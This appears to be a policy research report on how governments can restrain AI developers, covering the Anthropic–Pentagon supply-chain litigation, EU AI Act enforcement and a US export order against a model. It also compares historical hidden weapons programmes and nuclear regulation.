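In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted more limits on its model than the government did. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

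On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

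The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
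| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2-1, 25 September 2026 |
| Result | A permanent block on the designation | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had almost no evidence of a security risk. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government first claimed that Anthropic could get into the model through a back door after delivery, then backed away from this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", which officials based on Anthropic's criticism of them in the press.

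Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. She also said the officials had hardly acted as if they feared sabotage. They had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, had kept negotiating a contract with it after the ban, and were still discussing the use of Mythos. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

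The D.C. Circuit applied the broader law, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without bad intent, and that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, which shaped how the product worked, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He rejected the retaliation claim because the majority believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its advocacy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

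Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a national security threat.

The majority was right that an army needs to know whether its equipment will work, whatever the supplier's motives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same point, arguing that the California decision underrates the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But there was little evidence that Anthropic would enforce its two limits through the model itself. According to the California record, the limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could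 neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The refusals the government cited in that case happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

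Henderson's worry is also hard to dismiss. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly every developer could qualify as a risk under the majority's reading. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise says the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, including by the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case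 because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The designation has cost Anthropic business throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case, judging that the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict mattered more than the financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the Pentagon did not get what it originally wanted, Claude without the two restrictions. A designation lets the government stop buying a product and make its contractors stop too, but it does not force the developer to change the product.

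### What the European Commission can do

The European Union set out its powers over developers in advance, in the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

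A developer that keeps evaluators out or ignores a demand to withdraw a model can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. A company might accept such a fine if withdrawing its best model would cost more.

The Commission must explain the legal basis and purpose of a request for access, and it must hear the company before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had none of these protections on 12 June, when it received a letter with no details and had to act that evening. But a process with documents, evaluations and hearings would probably have taken weeks or months to reach Fable 5, which would have been too slow if Sacks was right about the danger. The Commission's powers were only four months old at the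 start of December, so there has been little time to see how it balances speed against fairness.

The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but it cannot stop the developer from selling the same model to Americans. A developer that finds the rules too demanding could leave Europe, but it would lose its European customers.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observes that the fight over military use could not take the same form in Europe. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so the Commission could not use it to make a developer drop limits on weapons or surveillance. A national defence ministry might still find its own ways to pressure a supplier.

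### Do governments already have enough power?

The Fable 5 order is good evidence that governments have the power to stop a developer. One department shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users in an evening, without a new law or a court hearing, and the company complied while publicly disagreeing. A licensing system would probably not have worked faster.

But the order worked as a worldwide recall partly by accident. Commerce had restricted access by foreigners, and Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies that use frontier models to identify which users are foreign nationals and to review their access controls. If developers learn to sort customers by nationality to comply with export law, the next such order would leave the model available to Americans, including criminals, and would be less useful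 against a dangerous model.

The same sort of letter could partly restrict internal use by barring foreign employees from working with the weights. The legal basis for such a letter is strongest here. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects the government's theory about customers but accepts that employees who handle weights directly are probably a different case. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the problem. Over time it would also make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

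American citizens could continue to use the model in an American data centre, because nobody would be releasing technology to a foreigner. For the same reason, export law gives officials no clear way to stop a training run that a company carries out at home with citizens and permanent residents. Officials could slow the run by barring staff who are neither, and they could block the transfer of the weights to a data centre abroad. But a developer could comply with every export rule and still use a dangerous model for its own research.

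The other American tools do not fill this gap. A supply chain designation controls purchases by the government and its contractors, so it does not affect a model that a company keeps for internal use. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act as a way to make Anthropic supply more, and a law for compelling supply is an awkward basis for ordering a company to stop. The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw and recall are also mainly useful for models on the market. It could perhaps demand that a developer reduce the risk from an internal model, if Kwon and Casper are right that the AI Act covers most such models.

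Commerce also needed someone to tell it about the jailbreak before it could act against Fable. The US government had taken part in testing before the launch, but the warning that prompted the order reportedly came from Amazon. If a model stays inside the company, there may be no outside partner to warn the government.

No one has tested what happens when a developer defies an order. Anthropic refused requests from two departments but complied when Commerce sent it a legal order. The threat of prison and the loss of government goodwill would probably persuade most companies with offices and customers in the United States to comply. They would be less persuasive to a company that expected a few more weeks of work to put it far ahead of everyone else.

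### The risk of political punishment

A power that officials can use quickly and in secret is also easy to use against their critics. Anthropic had reason to suspect in June that the government was using its power this way. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Two months later, Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company in the Pentagon dispute.

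Some evidence suggests that the June order was not meant as punishment. It came from a different department, apparently in response to a warning from one of Anthropic's own investors. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Commerce also lifted the controls after 18 days, which suggests that it wanted a problem fixed or the dispute ended, since a government intent on punishing Anthropic could have kept them in place longer. On balance, a real security concern probably prompted the order, but bad relations may well have made it harsher.

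Outsiders cannot be sure whether officials are punishing dangerous models or disloyal companies, and that uncertainty is itself harmful. It gives developers a reason to work on good relations with the government, perhaps instead of better safeguards. It also gives them a reason to disclose less. When Anthropic launched Fable, it said that its safeguards would not stop every jailbreak. If officials can treat such an admission as grounds for a recall, the next company may not make one, and governments get much of what they know about frontier models from these admissions. The same discretion would let officials overlook a dangerous model from a company they like.

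Emergencies can require action before a hearing, which is the usual argument for discretion. This justifies a fast first order, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons from the company or leaving the order in place without review. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that independent testing shows to be too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, which several licensing proposals attempt to do. An independent review would have to reach a decision within days to be of much use, since the June order lasted only 18 days and Legion had filed its lawsuit just a week before the order ended.

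## How did past weapons programmes hide behind civilian or private fronts?

Past weapons programmes hid mainly by doing real civilian work alongside the secret work, which gave outsiders an innocent explanation for most of what they noticed. A front organisation is a body whose declared civilian purpose hides another programme. The Soviet Union ran one with tens of thousands of employees. A religious group in Japan used its legal status and its companies to hide its production of nerve gas, and a Pakistani scientist sold nuclear technology through private traders in several countries.

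The US government could act against Fable 5 because someone had told it about the jailbreak. The people behind these older programmes tried to make sure nobody talked, but warning signs still reached governments, and officials were often slow to act on them.

### A weapons programme inside a medicines agency

The Soviet government created Biopreparat in April 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides no inspectors. Biopreparat did research and development for the military, but it was officially a civilian agency under the administration that ran the country's microbiological industry, and its name means roughly "bio-medication". Every director from 1974 to 2001 held a military rank. Biopreparat had 30,000 to 40,000 employees and led the largest known biological weapons programme.

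Biopreparat's cover held up because much of it was true. By 1988 the organisation had about 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the Soviet production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Its five dual-use plants followed a 1950s Soviet practice of building civilian factories that could switch to weapons in wartime. The Soviet authorities started the first large one, at Berdsk in Siberia, in 1957. A military design bureau kept the weapons equipment in these plants ready for use. In peacetime, a visitor who did not find that equipment would have seen a factory making its declared products.

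Employees were best placed to notice, but the agency divided up the work so that few of them saw the whole. In 1974, a general from the Ministry of Defence invited Vladimir Pasechnik, a Leningrad biologist, to set up an institute with an unlimited budget for staff and Western equipment. Pasechnik expected to develop vaccines. Although he was the institute's director, he did not realise that he had joined a vast weapons programme until about two years after his laboratory opened in 1981.

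Foreign companies saw parts of Biopreparat too. Kanatzhan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, dealt with several Western pharmaceutical firms as the agency's first deputy director. This looked normal because an agency that made a country's antibiotics would want foreign partners and equipment.

Western governments had one strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they could not visit the site, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The laboratory belonged to the army, not to Biopreparat, so even proof of a leak might not have exposed the civilian network.

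Pasechnik exposed the network in 1989, when his superiors allowed him to travel abroad for the first time. They had rewarded him with a trip to France to sign a contract with an equipment maker, but he went to the British embassy in Paris instead. The programme he described was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected, and Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush used his account to press Mikhail Gorbachev to let inspectors in.

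The inspectors toured four sites in 1991 and met denials and evasions. Staff had stripped laboratories of equipment before the inspectors arrived, and production tanks that seemed designed for hazardous material were clean and sterile. The Soviet government maintained that the research had been defensive. Thanks to Pasechnik, the inspectors knew where to go and what to ask, but the cleaned-out sites offered little proof of an offensive programme.

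Alibek, who had been second in command of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Governments have good reason to be careful with defectors, who may tell their hosts what they want to hear because they depend on them, and who may know only part of a divided programme. But matching accounts from two insiders who left separately, one of them so senior, were much harder to dismiss than a single account.

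### Why the site visits lapsed

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. That September the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement. It allowed each side to visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with protection for commercial secrets. The three governments would then work out terms for visits to military sites.

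British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, some of them commercial, before the visits stopped. Russia insisted on reciprocity, so a Western request for access could lead Russia to ask for access to an American or British site. Private drug companies had trade secrets to protect and little reason to welcome foreign inspectors. The governments never agreed on terms for military sites, and Russia kept its main military biological laboratories closed.

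The agreement set no penalty for refusing a visit, so the United States and Britain could only apply political pressure. They also wanted Yeltsin's cooperation on nuclear weapons, which gave them a reason to avoid a public quarrel. Pasechnik and Alibek had told them about the programme, but they still needed Russia's consent to check whether it had ended.

### A religious group with its own nerve gas

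Aum Shinrikyo had no state behind it. Shoko Asahara, who had started it as a yoga school in 1984, taught that Armageddon was near and that only his followers would be saved. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, after members had picketed the office handling the decision. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a US staff report on the group, says this gave Aum "de facto immunity" from official oversight and prosecution. Recognition also brought large tax breaks. A postwar law barred officials from investigating a recognised group's religious activities or doctrine, and they interpreted the ban so broadly that it covered the group's businesses.

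Aum grew quickly under this protection. The Senate staff put its net worth at less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) in 1989 and more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) in 1995, when by its own count it had 50,000 members worldwide. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that it eventually operated in seven countries on four continents, with its largest organisation in Russia. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Aum smuggled in a Russian helicopter through an Austrian trading company. Aum could easily explain its closed compounds because it was a religious community, and its chemical purchases because it owned companies. After the Tokyo attack, Asahara still claimed that the chemicals were for legitimate manufacturing.

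The government's reluctance to investigate religious groups probably protected Aum more than the wording of the law did. Police could always investigate crimes, and in October 1990 a court convicted Aum members of breaking a land-use law. Labour-safety rules and compulsory schooling also applied to the compounds, but local authorities did not enforce them. Japanese officials and experts told the Senate staff that a criminal investigation of a religious group would be "difficult if not impossible" in practice, partly because the government was so reluctant to start one.

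Aum also made itself harder to scrutinise. It filed more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its recognition, according to Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway*. News organisations that reported on its behaviour often ended up in court, and some reporters who investigated the group were physically attacked.

### What the Japanese police knew

The warnings began within months of Aum's recognition. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for opponents of the group, along with his wife and one-year-old son. An Aum badge turned up in the family's home, and a follower later tipped off the police, who did not solve the case until 1995. In June 1993 about 100 people in Tokyo complained of fumes from a building with links to Aum. Members later admitted they had been trying to spread anthrax. Three months after the complaints,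 two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft.

In April 1994, lawyers who opposed Aum told the police in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, that Asahara was talking about the nerve gas sarin. The police did not put the group under surveillance.

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city west of Tokyo. Eight people eventually died, and more than 600 fell ill. Aum was targeting three judges to stop them from ruling against it in a land dispute. The former owner's lawyer had accused Aum of using a dummy company to buy the land. The judges were due to rule within weeks, but all three fell ill and the court postponed its decision.

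Police first suspected a local resident, Yoshiyuki Kono, who was the first to report the gas and kept chemicals at home. Nothing in his house could have caused the poisoning. On 9 July a foul smell spread around Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji, and damaged vegetation. Police went to the compound, but Aum turned them away and they did not pursue the matter, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the work on Aum's sarin plant there to between November 1993 and late December 1994, so it was under way when police came.

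Within a month of the Matsumoto attack, Nagano prefectural police had traced purchases of raw materials for sarin to an Aum front company. By early August the National Police Agency (NPA), which coordinates the regional forces, knew about these purchases and knew that the victims included a judge hearing a case against Aum. In October a detective, disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables, collected soil near Aum's compound. The police laboratory found sarin residue in it and reported the result on 16 November.

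### Why they waited four months

Takashi Kakimi, who ran the NPA's Criminal Affairs Bureau at the time, said almost nothing about the case for nearly three decades. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives his account. Nine days after the laboratory report, his bureau had a plan for 600 investigators to search Aum's facilities within two to three months. On 15 December the agency's leaders discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search would be premature. In late February they scheduled it for early March with about 3,000 investigators, but it was delayed again.

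Kakimi gives several reasons. The police wanted to base the search on the confinement of a former nurse and an inn operator, but lacked the evidence to arrest anyone for either. Japan had no law against making or possessing sarin until April 1995, which helps explain why the police tried to base a warrant on kidnapping even though they had proof of nerve gas. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's book on the case, adds that police feared for the lives of officers entering the plant and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency.

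Jurisdiction was another obstacle. The NPA wanted Tokyo's larger and better-equipped force to take part, but Aum had committed no known crime in Tokyo, so only the Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa forces could investigate. Tokyo's police joined after Aum members abducted a notary office employee in the city on 28 February, and the two agencies then set the search for 22 March.

By then Aum had ample warning. The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, had reported the soil finding on its front page on 1 January. On 16 March a weekly magazine reported that police were preparing a major raid. Six Aum followers also served in Tokyo's police force, so someone inside may have told the group the date. On the morning of 20 March, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 14 people, the last of whom died in 2020, and sickened more than 6,000, according to ABC News' *30 years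 after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The Japanese government came to believe that Aum meant the attack to disrupt the search.

"We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). The police did not need to foresee the subway attack, because they already had a chemical purchase, a motive and a laboratory result linking Aum to the Matsumoto attack, which had killed people. Kakimi's defence still has some merit. Schreiber recounts that even Andrew Marshall, a journalist who correctly suspected Aum of the Matsumoto attack, wrote in the spring of 1995 that parts of the case did not add up. Marshall doubted that a group would commit mass murder to influence a civil lawsuit.

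Police pressure short of a full raid might also have achieved a good deal. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) examined Aum's weapons work in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, they drew on extensive interviews with members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports their finding that police pursued the group very laxly, but that occasional police action still made Aum shelve its programmes several times.

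An inspection that finds nothing can still make a secret programme slower and harder to run. The visit to Kamikuishiki in July 1994 may be an example. The officers never got past the gate, but Aum apparently feared they would return, so it destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto. The Senate staff reports a view that losing the truck influenced Aum's use of a much cruder method to attack Tokyo the following year.

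Aum's chemical work succeeded, but its biological work failed. Danzig attributed the difference to skill, saying that trained people can follow a recipe for a chemical agent, while biological work requires hands-on experience. If models at Anthropic's CB-1 threshold can make up for some missing skill, a similar group in future might need fewer experts, leaving fewer people who could report it.

The Japanese state overwhelmed Aum once it decided to act. About 3,000 police searched 25 facilities on 22 March, and by early September they had made nearly 400 arrests. The group survived in a reduced form, and by 2001 officials could inspect it at any time and required it to report on its members and finances every three months. Japan had been strong enough to stop Aum before the attack, but it created these oversight powers only afterwards.

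### A nuclear business spread over several countries

Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a government while running a private trade in the same technology. From the 1970s he led Pakistan's secret work on enriching uranium, the process that makes it usable in a bomb, at Kahuta near Islamabad. The network of suppliers he built to equip the programme later sold enrichment equipment and knowledge to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, the network's goods ranged from centrifuge blueprints to weapons designs and parts, and it had a transport system to deliver them.

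Khan directed a network of middlemen who worked for themselves or for companies, according to *The nuclear black market*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. No single company or government owned the network. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, identified about 40 people who had worked with him, Agence France-Presse reported.

They used ordinary trade as cover. A workshop could make a precision part without knowing its purpose, and a shipping agent could forward the crate without opening it. Dubai was the main transit point from the late 1970s, when Khan was still buying for Pakistan. Mishra (2006) cites a 1980 report that Canadian equipment was reaching Pakistan through a trading company in Dubai. Export controls apply country by country, so a shipment could leave a country with strict rules for an acceptable destination and then be sent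 on elsewhere.

Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, notes that the Washington Post named Khan in 1979 and reported that he had left a Dutch enrichment plant four years earlier with lists of its subcontractors and probably its blueprints. Specialists then followed his activities for about 30 years. Yet Albright, in *Nuclear Black Markets*, told Congress that Khan had outwitted Western governments and intelligence agencies for most of his career.

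Western governments knew that Khan was buying for Pakistan, but they were slower to see that he had also begun to sell. They sometimes had reasons not to press the matter, since the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan during the 1980s. Mishra argues that the weak American response to known smuggling made Pakistan more confident. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, so investigating him would have been politically risky for any government there.

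### The BBC China

Spies were mainly responsible for exposing the network. American intelligence had at least partly infiltrated it by 2000. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the CIA penetrated a Malaysian company that was making centrifuges, and this led it to a cargo on the BBC China, a German-owned ship. The ship had loaded in Dubai and was bound for Libya when it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* recounts. The authorities removed centrifuge parts from it.

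The journalist Gordon Corera described the diplomacy around the seizure in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2006). In a New York hotel room in 2003, CIA director George Tenet confronted President Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan with the details of Khan's activities. That December, Libya announced that it was giving up a nuclear weapons programme few people knew it had. A telephone call from Secretary of State Colin Powell to Musharraf at the end of January 2004 ended Khan's career.

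American intelligence therefore knew something about the network for about three years before the seizure. Acting early against one supplier would have warned the others and might have left Khan free to replace it, but while the Americans waited, the network kept supplying Libya. The Japanese police faced a similar choice in December 1994 and also waited for a stronger case. Their delay had far worse consequences because Aum could attack as soon as it felt threatened, while Libya was still a long way from a bomb.

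### What did Pakistan's government know?

Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him and kept him under house arrest, and Pakistan did not allow foreign investigators to question him in person. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and claimed that the army had known about a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. The government denied this.

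There are good reasons to doubt that Khan acted alone. The army guarded his laboratory, and flying heavy equipment out would have been difficult without official help. Pakistan also obtained missile technology from North Korea, so a trade between the two states would have made sense.

The sales to Libya look more like a private business. Workshops outside Pakistan made many of the parts, Khan and his associates took the money, and it is hard to see what Pakistan gained. The most plausible explanation is that official involvement varied by customer and was greater in the North Korean deals than in the Libyan ones. Outsiders can't establish how involved officials were without access to Khan or Pakistan's files.

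It is unclear whether Pakistani officials approved of Khan's sales, so it is hard to know which remedy would have worked. If he deceived them, Pakistan needed better oversight of its own laboratory, but if they approved, only pressure from other states could have stopped him.

The trade continued after Khan's career ended. Only a few of the 40 or so associates IISS identified were in prison by 2007. Time's *A New Nuke Black Market for Iran?* reported that the institute had found parts of his supply network still active and believed Iran had built a network at least as large. RUSI contrasted Pakistan's claim to have broken up Khan's operation with a European intelligence report that middlemen and front companies working for Iran, Syria and Pakistan were still approaching engineering firms.

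### The garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small Californian city of Reedley, saw a garden hose coming out of a hole in a warehouse wall. The building had supposedly been empty for more than a decade. She knocked, and people in white coats let her in. Inside she found freezers, about 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of diseases, including HIV. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* reconstructs the case from court files, documents and interviews with local officials.

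Universal Meditech, later replaced by Prestige Biotech, operated the laboratory without a licence. Its head, Jiabei Zhu, used a false name and faced an arrest warrant in Canada. Selling medical test kits gave the business an ordinary purpose, but investigators could not see why it needed the mice and pathogens. Zhu had moved there in a hurry from a similar illegal site in Fresno after a fire and a threat of eviction. Nobody has shown that he was making weapons. Federal prosecutors charged him in October 2023 with fraud and false statements.

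Harper reported what she had seen to the county and the FBI. According to local officials, the FBI told her about two months later that it had closed its investigation because it believed the site held no weapons of mass destruction. That may well have been correct, but the city of 26,000 people still had to deal with the vials. City officials obtained an inspection warrant in March 2023, then spent weeks seeking help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC arrived on 2 May, after the local congressman intervened.

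The CDC counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents by reading the labels. It did not test any samples, including those in vials with coded labels or no labels, even after local officials offered to pay. It concluded that there was no evidence of select agents, the pathogens that the US government regulates most strictly. During the clean-up in July, workers reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola", but nobody could produce a photograph. The workers had destroyed the contents before the CDC replied to a question about the freezer.

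The committee blamed the CDC for these unanswered questions, but the agency told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the criticism. The committee exists to investigate the Chinese Communist Party and had a political interest in a Chinese fugitive's laboratory. Its senior Democrat warned against speculation. Even so, nobody can now find out what was in the vials. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that the committee finished its work unable to answer essential questions.

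The discovery is less disputed. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, Reedley's city manager credited an observant officer who noticed something strange. The officer, Harper, was enforcing a building code, and no federal system for monitoring dangerous pathogens had led her there.

### The cases compared

| Case | Owner | Cover | Size | Time undetected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
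| Biopreparat | Soviet state | Civilian agency that made real medicines | 30,000–40,000 employees, about 40 facilities | About 15 years (1974–1989) | Pasechnik's defection, which Alibek later confirmed |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Private religious group | Religious status and companies | 50,000 members by its own count; few worked on weapons | One to two years from the start of chemical work in 1993 | Purchase records and soil samples, but police searched only after the Tokyo attack |
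| Khan network | Private traders under a state scientist; the state's role is in dispute | Ordinary international trade | About 40 known associates | A decade or more for the sales abroad | CIA infiltration, followed by the seizure of a cargo |
| Reedley laboratory (no known weapons purpose) | Private company | Test-kit business in a supposedly empty warehouse | One warehouse | Unknown | A garden hose |

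Biopreparat is strong evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret for years, since tens of thousands of people worked there for 15 years before a senior insider reached the West. But the Soviet Union could keep its scientists from travelling and punish those who spoke, while a private company in a democracy can do much less to stop its staff from leaving. Even Aum, which killed critics and confined members who tried to leave, could not prevent a follower from contacting the police. Defectors are therefore a more promising source of information about private fronts than about state ones, provided that somebody takes them seriously.

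Inspectors did not make the initial discovery in any of the four cases, unless Harper counts as an inspector, but their visits later helped to check what someone else had reported. The most useful early evidence was often something a front could not avoid leaving, such as the records of Aum's chemical purchases or the traces in the soil around its plant. Fronts work by keeping such clues apart. In Japan, one police force had the purchase records, another had the complaint about fumes, and a third had the people and equipment for a raid.

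Detection also achieved much less than it could have because officials were slow to act on what they found. Japanese police had proof of sarin for four months before the subway attack, and vials remained in Reedley for months after Harper's first visit. In both places, the authorities struggled to decide who should act and under what law. In the Soviet case, however, Western governments knew whom to confront but could not compel an answer.

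Four cases are too few to show which method of discovery works best, and they are not a random sample. Programmes that nobody has discovered are missing, so the table probably understates how long a good front can last. If many programmes have no defectors and remain secret, the table also makes defectors look more reliable than they are. The chairman of the House committee made the same point about laboratories like the one in Reedley, saying that nobody knows how many others there are in the United States. Iraq hid much of its nuclear work until it lost a war in 1991, and nobody can count on a war to expose a hidden programme.

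The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because programmes that police or regulators stop early rarely become famous, and those that never start because their founders fear an inspection leave no record. Aum's habit of shelving its work when police came near suggests that fear of discovery does deter programmes, but nobody can count how many it has prevented.

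## How have civilian institutions controlled dual-use technology?

Civilian institutions have had the most success with nuclear material and industrial chemicals, which inspectors can weigh and compare with the owner's records. They have done much worse with biology, where someone can grow a weapon from a few living cells. The main arrangements differ in what people must declare, who inspects them, what counts as suspicious and what happens to violators.

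### A commission that owned the material

When the Second World War ended, the US government owned nearly everything an American would have needed to build an atomic bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred it all from the army's Manhattan Project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the Commission's five members, and the Senate confirmed them. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. A private body could own a plant for producing this material only if the plant was for research and the Commission judged it too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

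The US Atomic Energy Act required a licence to transfer more than trivial amounts of uranium or thorium once the ore had been mined, and the Atomic Energy Commission could demand reports from anyone who held, refined or shipped these materials. Inventors had to report discoveries useful for weapons or for producing fissionable material. The Commission's own employees inspected contractors and licensees, and the Act required frequent inspections wherever researchers produced fissionable material.

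A laboratory or hospital that wanted the material had to state the intended use. If it used the material for anything else, the Commission had to take it back. The Commission could also revoke a licence at any time, and the FBI investigated violations.

The Act also controlled knowledge. "Restricted data" covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. A physicist's new idea could therefore be secret before she told anyone. The FBI had to investigate people before they saw such data, and anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

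The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Licensed companies had to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. The encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* links the change to the Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953, after which extreme secrecy seemed less useful and allies more useful. Republicans on the responsible congressional committee had wanted private ownership from the start.

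Those accounts could show that material was missing, but not why. In 1965 the Commission found that a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Investigators never established how much had ended up in pipes and waste, or whether anyone had stolen any of it.

An AI regulator controls almost none of what the Commission controlled. CAISSI does not own the leading models or the data centres that train them. It can't make a company's research secret or decide who may work on it. The 1946 Act mostly moved property between parts of the government, but under a similar law for AI, the government would have to take data centres and model weights from private owners and probably compensate them.

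The Commission's ownership and secrecy powers were better at keeping bombs out of private American hands than at stopping a rival state from building them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project.

### Nuclear inspectors and the rest of the site

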